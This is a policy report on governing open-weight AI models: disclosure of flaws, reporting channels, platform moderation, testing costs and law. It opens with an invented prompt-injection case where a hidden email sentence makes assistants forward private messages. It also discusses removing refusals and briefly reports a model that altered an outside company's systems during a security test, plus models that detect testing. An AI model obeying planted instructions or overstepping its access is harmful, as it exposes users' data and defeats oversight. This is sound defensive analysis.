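Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes an open-weight model abandon its instructions. Anyone who hides the sentence in an email can get an assistant built on the model to forward the recipient's private messages. It works on seven of the ten popular derivatives the researcher tests. This case is invented, but CAISI's hijacking tests found similar weaknesses in real models. The researcher has to decide whom to tell, what to tell them and when to make the flaw public.

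### Coordinated disclosure

In software, researchers usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and agrees to wait a set time before publishing. Without that deadline, the vendor could postpone the repair indefinitely. The vendor writes a patch, customers install it, and the finder then publishes the details, often with an identifier from CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

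Flaw reporting is under strain even for ordinary software, because AI tools find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling such reports, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

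An open-weight model may have no vendor who can repair the flaw. The original developer could train a corrected version, but that would not change the seven derivatives. Their makers would usually have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model, and anyone who had compressed the results would have to repeat the compression. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Some makers will have lost interest or left no contact details.

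Old copies also remain in use. This happens with software too, but a file of weights doesn't check for updates as many programs do. A waiting period before publishing a flaw can make this worse, because interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. After a 60-day wait, many early users would already have the flawed files.

Publication is also riskier when nobody can patch the old copies, because it gives attackers a method that keeps working. But if the researcher stays silent, the businesses running those copies can't protect themselves. One compromise is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transluce generally publishes a security vulnerability within 60 days of telling the developer about it. It may also alert other developers and hosting platforms if it thinks the flaw affects them. But it reserves the right to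 withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch.

In the email case, the researcher could publish the list of affected models and advise businesses to make their assistants ask before sending anything. The researcher would share the exact sentence only with people who needed it to test a repair.

Secrecy matters much less for some other flaws. Someone who has a model's weights and wants help with malware can remove its refusals in minutes, so a newly published jailbreak gives them little. The email attacker, however, doesn't control the victim's copy and cannot retrain it, so publishing the sentence would give them what they need.

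Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also fits open weights poorly, because it requires a specific, feasible technical fix. A serious flaw without such a fix might therefore count as a "behavioral flaw", and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn developers about those in advance.

### A standard report and protection for testers

In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its three main parts: a standard report, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on.

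The report would identify the system, give the relevant dates, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. It would also list the policies the flaw violates and include tags to help recipients set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, the researchers recommend stating how often the bad answer appears. For example, if the hidden sentence worked in 38 of 50 attempts, the report would give a success rate of 76%. With that many attempts, the true rate probably lies between 63% and 86%.

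A report on an open-weight model should also identify the exact file and setup so that others can repeat the test. It should list the derivatives tested, including the three on which the attack failed, because those failures might show a developer which kinds of further training remove the weakness.

The Center would send reports to everyone who could act on them, including data providers, developers, hosting platforms, application makers and government agencies. A flaw in one system often exists in similar ones, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The Center would also set the waiting period before publication and handle requests to extend it.

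The legal protection, known as a safe harbour, would be a company's promise not to sue testers who followed its rules. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service sometimes forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which could deter legitimate research. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the researchers also wanted protection from punitive account bans. Testers of open-weight models need this less while they work on their own machines, since they have no account to lose. They need it when they test a hosted copy or a company's assistant, as the researcher would have to do to show that the email attack works on a real product.

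Companies and researchers have since adopted parts of the proposal. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on an earlier US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Evaluators have also begun to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires them to publish a disclosure policy, and Transluce wrote its policy to comply.

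The closest equivalent to the proposed Center is an open-source web form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that lets someone send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. It requires six answers and has room for up to 30. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including security researchers, some of whom used early versions to report real flaws they had found. This helped improve the form, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

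FLARE-AI protects the people who file reports by not storing the reports centrally, but this also prevents it from managing a waiting period as the Center would. It does not yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. A report that named the original model would therefore not automatically reach the makers of the seven affected derivatives. Lineage records could identify them, but most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

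### Flaw reports and incident reports

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The hidden sentence is a flaw, and if someone uses it to steal a company's emails, the theft is an incident.

A flaw report should let someone else reproduce the problem, and it goes first to people who might fix it. An incident report should record what happened, when, and who was harmed, and it may need to reach the police, a regulator or people who can help the victims. One flaw can lead to hundreds of incidents. An incident can also occur without anything the maker would consider a flaw. If a criminal uses an uncensored derivative to write malware, the derivative has worked as its maker intended, though it may have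 broken the hosting platform's rules.

News coverage and databases can blur the difference between a flaw and an incident. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined image-editing tools on Hugging Face, which hosts models and small web applications called Spaces. AI Forensics gave nine leading models an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. The test revealed a flaw without harming anyone, because the person in the picture did not exist. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in its incidents monitor, uses the same seven results to explain why the case belongs there.

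AI Forensics also collected evidence closer to an incident record by monitoring what people asked such tools to do. It found that 73% of requests were sexual, and that 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many images users obtained or how many people were harmed.

The table shows the main channels available in late 2026. Most of the details come from Longpre and colleagues' survey of 12 reporting systems.

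| Channel | What it accepts | Systems covered | Sharing or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI vulnerability programmes | Vulnerabilities | The company's own | Some coordination; allow public disclosure |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | OpenAI's own | Neither |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Any | Coordinates between organisations; allows public disclosure |
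| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | Any | Coordinates between organisations |
| AVID, an AI vulnerability database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Any | Allows public disclosure |
| AI Incident Database and OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Any | Allow public disclosure |
| Hugging Face's report button and safety email | Content that breaks its rules | Material on its site | Staff may remove it |
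| FLARE-AI | All flaws and incidents | Any | The reporter chooses the recipients |

Only three of the 12 reporting systems surveyed accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The only developers in the survey were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so someone who finds a flaw in a Qwen derivative would learn little from it about how to reach Alibaba, let alone the person who made the derivative.

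Reports about child sexual abuse material need separate treatment, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI has a question about this material at the start and directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses in both open and closed models. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that reports of near misses would be especially valuable, because an agent that tries to break a rule and fails rarely makes the news. Confidential reports would be less useful to outsiders who want to check how often open-weight models cause harm.

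### Repairs and warnings

The developer's first option is to publish a corrected version, which protects people who install it and could reduce the number of new flawed derivatives. Nobody seems to have measured how many operators switch after a safety fix. Even a quick correction could take months to reach a derivative that someone has fine-tuned, merged and compressed.

A warning on the model's page is faster but reaches only people who visit the page. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub applications using uncensored models mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Someone who installs a model through Ollama might never see a warning on Hugging Face. Derivatives also have their own pages, and each would need the warning.

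Advising defenders directly can help even if nobody replaces the weights. The companies running the seven affected derivatives could all stop their assistants from sending emails without approval, even without knowing the hidden sentence. This might also block similar attacks that nobody has found. SAFE's backers envisage sharing reusable tests, detection rules and configurations for this purpose. But advice helps only if someone has time to follow it, as OpenSSL's crowded inbox shows.

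Developers can also fix the weakness in the next release, and some indirect evidence suggests that they do. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted the publicly known hijacking attacks but did worse than US models against automated ones. This is consistent with Z.ai having trained it against published examples without removing the underlying weakness.

### What platforms have done

Hugging Face can act quickly when the danger is clear. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes how researchers found malware in models and reported it to the company. One model opened a connection that let an attacker control the downloader's computer, and Hugging Face removed the model within two days. The researchers also reported the attacker's server to Amazon's cloud service, which hosted it and took action too.

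Hugging Face has been less consistent about models that are dangerous mainly because of how people use them. In July 2025 journalists sent it links to models made to produce sexual deepfakes of celebrities, including one with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models but not all, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. In an undated case, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that it had removed models imitating the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

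In November 2026, Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others that could be used for them, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Some of those have legitimate uses, such as security research, so the total does not show how many break the rules.

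This partly reflects a choice about how open the platform should be. In Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, says the platform is necessarily permissive towards contributors. Platforms could let only verified members publish models, but that would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Malware is also easier to judge than an uncensored model, because it attacks the person who downloads it and a scanner can often recognise it. Deciding whether an uncensored model is for research or crime may require guessing its maker's intentions.

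Civitai made a much broader change in May 2025, when it announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. Users organised on Discord to save copies and uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Someone also built a search tool for the archive, which restored some of the convenience lost to the ban.

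The archive may still have been much smaller than the collection the ban removed from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. The two counts used different methods, and other copies may have survived elsewhere, so comparing the counts gives only a rough idea of how much the ban removed from easy public access.

Ollama's record is harder to assess. 10a Labs describes Ollama as a major source of uncensored models. It mentions no removals by Ollama, but it did not study how Ollama enforces its rules.

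### Refusal by hosts that run models

A company that runs models for other people has more control than one that only stores files. It can refuse to offer a model, filter its answers or close a customer's account. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that companies running models can monitor use much as application developers can.

AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. In August 2026 it built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces capable of producing fake nudes, so Hugging Face need not rely on complaints alone. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the original findings to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia,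 2026).

Other companies sell access to models without safeguards. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and offers an uncensored text model for $0.20 per million input tokens. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects using Venice's service or the model it had commissioned. A customer refused by a mainstream host may therefore easily find another. For example, the operator Unit 42 described could still use DeepSeek when OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests.

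### Persistence and convenience

These cases are relevant to the common objection that removing models is pointless because copies persist. 10a Labs makes a version of this argument about uncensored models. The makers of these models are also preparing for removals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards, is working to keep the tool available if platforms delete the models made with it, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

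The reply is that most people use whatever is easiest to find and run. 10a Labs' own data support this, since one family of uncensored models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications it found, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Thousands of alternatives exist, but few developers seem to look for them. Casper and colleagues also accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

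Both arguments can be right about different harms. Many people who make fake nudes appear to want a website that works immediately. If the site blocked the request, some would give up rather than learn to run a model at home. A skilled group planning a serious attack would probably find a copy of a removed model, and one successful attack could do more harm than stopping thousands of casual users would prevent. Removal is therefore more promising against common, low-effort abuse than against rare catastrophes.

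The evidence that convenience drives downloads is still indirect, because popular models may have advantages besides being easy to install. A better test would track downloads of a removed model and its surviving copies, alongside downloads of similar models that stayed online. Suppose downloads of the removed model and its copies fell from 10,000 a month to 3,000, while those of similar models fell from 10,000 to 8,000. The removal would then account for about 5,000 of the 7,000 lost downloads. Researchers could try this when a large account disappears, as the second-largest redistributor's did in 2026, but only if someone has saved the earlier download counts.

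## Dividing the work among researchers, civil society, platforms and governance bodies

No one is responsible for saving download counts before an account disappears, or for most other work on released models. Partnership on AI tried to work out who should do some of this work at a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. It listed 15 ways to reduce the risks of open models and considered which of four groups (developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers) could carry out each one. To combat fake nudes, for example, a developer can screen the training data, a hosting service can enforce rules against models made to generate them, and an application maker can give users a way to report abuse.

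All four groups build or distribute models. They do not include the universities and charities that do much of the outside testing, and journalists and governments get only a general role.

### Who is equipped for each task

To evaluate a released model, a group needs access to the model or the evidence of harm, the skill to interpret what it finds, and money. Some tasks also require legal power, and a group with a stake in the result is less credible. The table lists what each group most lacks, judging by how these groups have worked so far. Individual organisations can be much better placed than the rest of their group.

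| Task | Researchers | Civil society | Hosting platforms | Developers | Governance bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding copies | Access to platform records | Skill, money | Conflict of interest | Access to platform records | Money |
| Testing copies | Money | Skill, money | Skill, conflict of interest | Conflict of interest | Money |
| Retesting capability | Money, clearance for dangerous subjects | Skill, money, clearance | Skill | Conflict of interest | Conflict of interest |
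| Detecting harm | Access to victims and logs | Access to logs | Access to private use | Access to private use | Access before anyone complains |
| Reporting | Legal protection | Money | Conflict of interest | Conflict of interest | Conflict of interest |
| Acting | Legal power | Legal power | Reach beyond their own site | Access to existing copies | Legal power abroad |

Researchers' lack of access to platform records would be the easiest gap to close. Hugging Face knows when each file was uploaded and how often people requested it, while researchers see only what is public on the day they look. The company could publish a daily log of uploads, deletions and download counts without exposing personal data.

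Evidence of harm is harder to get. Charities, companies that run models and the police each see only part of it, and the police usually see their part only after someone complains.

The groups with the most money tend to have a stake in the result. Developers want their models to look safe, platforms benefit from a large catalogue, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. Charities aren't neutral either, since some campaign for stricter controls. Because no group is disinterested, groups with different interests need to be able to check the same result.

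Only platforms and governments can do much about a dangerous copy, and both have limited reach. Hugging Face cannot delete a file hosted on ModelScope. A European regulator can fine a company that offers a model in Europe, but it has little power over an anonymous hobbyist on another continent.

### What many testers add

Tse and colleagues count a larger pool of evaluators among the main benefits of open weights. The arithmetic is encouraging. If each of 20 testers has an independent 10% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

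1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Testers in different countries can also ask different questions. An English test is weak evidence of whether a model fine-tuned for another language still refuses harmful requests in that language. Someone in Nairobi can test a model in Swahili, with the slang a local fraudster would use.

Charities can help testers focus on harm that has already happened. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself is more likely to call a helpline than an AI institute. The people who answer may learn which website made the image, and can then tell testers where to look first.

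Outside testers of released weights are also harder to silence than METR was when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

### What they leave undone

The 88% figure assumes that the 20 testers look in different places. If they all run the same public benchmark, the chance of finding the flaw stays close to 10%. They have good reasons to do so, because a refusal test is cheap and produces a number that journalists can report. ADL, Cisco, Gray Swan and SaferAI all ran roughly that kind of test. None of them repeated OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, which costs far more and might find nothing.

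Independent testers' results are also difficult to combine. ADL and Cisco reached opposite verdicts on Gemma-3, and their methods differ too much to tell why.

No one is required to continue this work. 10a Labs' census stops in March 2026, and AISI's full comparison of Kimi K3 had not appeared on its blog three months after the weights were due. A charity's grant can end at any time. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of outside scrutiny depend on whether the people involved have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

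Work on dangerous subjects is the hardest to divide. Testing whether a model gives useful advice on pathogens takes specialists who can recognise a correct answer, a secure place to store it, and someone with the authority to decide what to publish. A university group that obtained working instructions from a model could not post them for other scientists to check. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that AI safety institutes and specialist agencies form partnerships to learn from each other's intelligence. They cite the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which routinely reviews new technologies. Such partnerships would also help outsiders if a university group could hand a suspicious result to the agency and leave the dangerous work to it.

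A sensible division would leave the expensive and dangerous tests to public institutes and the broad, cheap ones to everyone else, provided that they all share some basic tools. A single public body could avoid much of the duplication by doing everything itself, but its government would choose what to examine. CAISI's published series, for instance, concentrates on Chinese models.

### What coordination would fix

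Shared test sets would make results comparable. Every group could run the same 100 requests under the same settings and then add its own. Part of the set would have to stay private and change regularly, because developers can train models to do well on any requests that are public.

Calls for shared evaluation standards come from very different sources. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) calls for common international standards for testing models with offensive abilities and faster sharing of intelligence about AI-driven attacks. A commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, republished in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, mostly defends Chinese open models against American criticism, but it also calls for compatible evaluation standards, notification of serious incidents and a way to govern derivatives.

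**A common register** would show testers what others have already done. Each entry could identify a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one weight changes. It would also list the model's declared and inferred parents, and every test with its date and settings. Compressed copies have different hashes from the original, so the register would need the lineage methods to group them. A complete public list would also help people find the most harmful copies, so access to results that identify those copies should be restricted.

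Pooled computing would let small groups run tests they cannot afford now. Hugging Face already stores the model files, so testing them on its servers would avoid moving hundreds of terabytes. The company should provide the processors but should not choose the tests or see the results before others do.

**Agreed triggers** would settle who has to act and when. The nearest existing examples govern release. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 with three levels:

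| Level | The model's ability | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Release allowed |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Risk analysis, strict precautions, explicit approval and a test without safeguards; staged release considered |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No release unless DeepSeek can show an ample safety margin |

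The triggers are clear, but they shift as others release stronger models, so a model that needed a test without safeguards this year could fall into L1 next year. Tse and colleagues have a similar scale, with the most intensive outside audits and monitoring for models that surpass the best closed models and lighter checks for those well below them.

Each event that triggers testing after release would need a named group to respond and a deadline. For example, the group on duty could have two weeks to test any derivative that enters the 100 most downloaded models. A national institute could have a month to retest the five most widely used models after a new method raises one model's hacking score by ten points.

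Competing labs may also need legal permission to cooperate. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading US labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can work together on security threats. The institute proposes granting it only to labs that regularly release open-weight models after independent risk evaluations. This condition would also give testers more models to track.

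### European law

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties for developers of advanced open models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it matches the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk, including those who release the weights, must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

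The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cutoff.

However, gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Even if every processor had run at its theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic throughout the 2.1 million processor-hours of training, the total would be

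2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴.

The model with the most detailed public risk prediction may therefore have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it. Outside researchers could influence that decision. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, a panel of 60 independent experts now supports enforcement, and its alerts can lead to a designation. Civil society's formal role is mostly advisory. Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum had elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two chairs.

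Most of these duties fall on the developer, who sees little of what happens after release. De Gregorio criticised a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, on these grounds, because its monitoring measures assumed control that the developer no longer has. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the final Code recognises this difficulty and puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

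Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes requests that the Commission's AI Office sent to unnamed developers in late August, asking about outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The AI Office can also test models itself. It can test open-weight models without the developer's help, but it needs staff to do so, and its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

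### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is 700,000 processor-hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Removing the model's refusals can take minutes, so practically every uncensored derivative must fall far below the threshold, however harmful it is.

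Anyone who modifies a model and doesn't know or can't estimate its original training compute should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Those who exceed the threshold usually have to document only their own changes. But anyone who exceeds it with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

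The threshold also applies to each modifier separately. If four teams built on each other's work, each adding a quarter of the original compute, they would double the total training compute without any of them becoming a provider. OpenAI's prediction about gpt-oss also doesn't account for successive modifications by different teams.

Since 2 December 2026, a newer EU rule has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The undressing tools that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face look like clear targets, but it is less clear whether a stored file of weights counts as a "system" before anybody runs it. National authorities will enforce most of the ban, so enforcement will depend heavily on whether they have staff who can test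 such tools.

### China and the United States

China's main guidance covers users as well as developers. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has separate guidelines for developing models and for deploying, operating and using applications. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, its section on open models advises developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses.

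The framework is not binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Alibaba or Z.AI therefore has a reason to follow it that a foreign hobbyist does not. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on security assessments and outside testing, and has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

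In the United States, the government's voluntary review of new models reportedly excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which wanted to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to skip the review. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, which would not make such behaviour any less likely.

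Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a stronger answer to the usual objection, that reviewing safeguards is pointless if people can remove them, than MacCarthy's reply that closed models can lose their safeguards too. The reported exclusion concerns review before release, and CAISI still tests open models after they are released.

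The White House accord of September 2026 may indirectly affect some open models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board. They must hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or testing method.

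Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, so an auditor could reasonably examine how they tested those models beforehand. But the auditor checks a company's own controls, and the company has none over a derivative on someone else's computer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI did not sign. The December deadline therefore changes nothing for most of the heavily used open models and nearly all the derivatives.

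### The testers' own legal position

Testers also face legal limits. Downloading a model is usually lawful, but generating some of the outputs they might test for is not. In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if the image is synthetic and the aim is to test a model. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether a model can produce this material.

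This could be especially useful for open models, because an authorised charity could test modified copies that their makers will never test. It would not help volunteers or universities without authorisation. They can check whether an image model produces adult nudity and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children, and infer a risk if it does both. They cannot lawfully test the combination.

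Researchers looking for security flaws have somewhat better protection under HackerOne's safe harbour and the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research. Neither protects someone who generates illegal images. The safe harbour covers only products whose makers have adopted it, and the department's policy does not stop a company from suing. Some proposals for a "safe harbour" would protect different groups. De Gregorio's paper proposes one for developers who follow good practice, and the Manhattan Institute proposes one for labs that want to cooperate.

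### What a minimal programme would cost

The estimate below is for a programme that follows ten families of open-weight models for a year. In each family, it twice tests the 100 most downloaded copies and a random sample of 400 others.

| Work | Models | Tests per model | Assumed price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short safety test | 5,000 copies, twice | 100 requests | $5 per copy | $50,000 |
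| Full test of outliers | 250 copies, twice | Several runs of a full benchmark | $150 per copy | $75,000 |
| Hacking retest | 10 base models, twice | 10 simulated networks, 10 attempts on each | $46 per attempt | $92,000 |
| Malicious fine-tuning | 2 base models, once | One dangerous subject | $250,000 per model | $500,000 |
| Staff | – | – | 12 people at $200,000 each | $2,400,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **About $3.1 million** |

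The $46 price for a long attempt with GLM-5.2 is calculated from AISI's figures. The other prices are assumptions. Five dollars would rent four processors for half an hour at $2 an hour each, leaving $1 for grading the answers. Of the 12 staff, six would run and check the tests, three would work with charities, police and companies on evidence of harm, two would maintain the register and one would handle reports.

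Staff account for 77% of the total. Doubling the number of copies in both safety tests would add only 4%, less than one more salary, so a shortage of computing does not explain why so few derivatives get tested. The estimate leaves out secure facilities for biology, legal advice and the cost of building the simulated networks. It also allows far less for malicious fine-tuning than the millions that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend. Taking biological risks seriously would cost considerably more.

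The money could come from governments, charities or the industry. OpenAI's $500,000 prize fund for outside testers of gpt-oss would pay for just under two months of the programme. Larger contributions from developers would make testers dependent on the companies whose models they test, unless the money went into a common fund with an independent board. Government money brings political priorities, but governments can more easily promise it for several years. A five-year commitment would cost about $16 million and would let the programme retest the same weights as methods improved.

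## Whether harm has matched the assessments

gpt-oss has been public for 16 months and some open image models for more than four years, long enough to compare what people predicted with what followed. It is easy to make such a comparison come out either way. People who think open weights are safe can point out that no downloaded model is known to have caused a catastrophe, and people who think they are dangerous can point to thousands of uncensored copies. But few assessments predicted a catastrophe by any particular date, and an uncensored copy is not in itself harm.

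### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison establishes what the assessors predicted, and what evidence would count against it, before anyone looks at the incidents. OpenAI predicted that a maliciously retrained gpt-oss would stay below the company's High threshold in biology. That prediction is about ability, so a controlled trial could refute it if novices did much better laboratory work with the altered model than with a web search. An absence of attacks could not confirm it, because few people may have wanted to carry one out. OpenAI also claimed that the release adds little to the risk from existing open-weight models. Evidence of attacks that worked with gpt-oss but would have failed with DeepSeek R1 would count against that claim.

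The comparison also needs a defined time period, an estimate of how likely investigators were to notice the harm and trace it, and a judgment about what would have happened without the release. The last is usually the hardest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, describes estimating a system's effect on risk after deployment as complex and dependent on context. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what was already available, and that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so pre-release scores are less trustworthy.

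An assessment can misjudge what a model can do. It can also get that right and misjudge how many people will use the model to cause harm. If *N* is the number of attempted attacks a year and *p* the share that succeed, the release adds

*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀

successful attacks a year, where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it. Suppose there would have been 200 attempts without the model, of which 10% would have succeeded. The assessors predict, correctly, that the model will raise the success rate to 12%. If the number of attempts stays at 200, the release adds four successful attacks. If the model makes attacking so cheap that there are 1,000 attempts, it adds 100. Pre-release tests mostly try to estimate *p*₁, and hardly any try to estimate *N*₁.

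### GPT-2

The oldest useful case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive social media posts. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first, which had 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that OpenAI released the next version in May, the third in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, nine months after the announcement.

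OpenAI spent the interval looking for misuse of GPT-2. It divided possible abusers into unskilled people with few resources, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and very few explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little understanding of the technology. OpenAI concluded that the less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

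OpenAI had judged the model's ability more accurately. Researchers at Cornell University showed volunteers the most readable of GPT-2's fake news stories, and the volunteers rated those from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. Choosing the best stories made the model look more capable, but a propagandist could do the same. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to reproduce each ideology. GPT-2 could apparently do much of what OpenAI feared, but hardly anyone seems to have used it that way.

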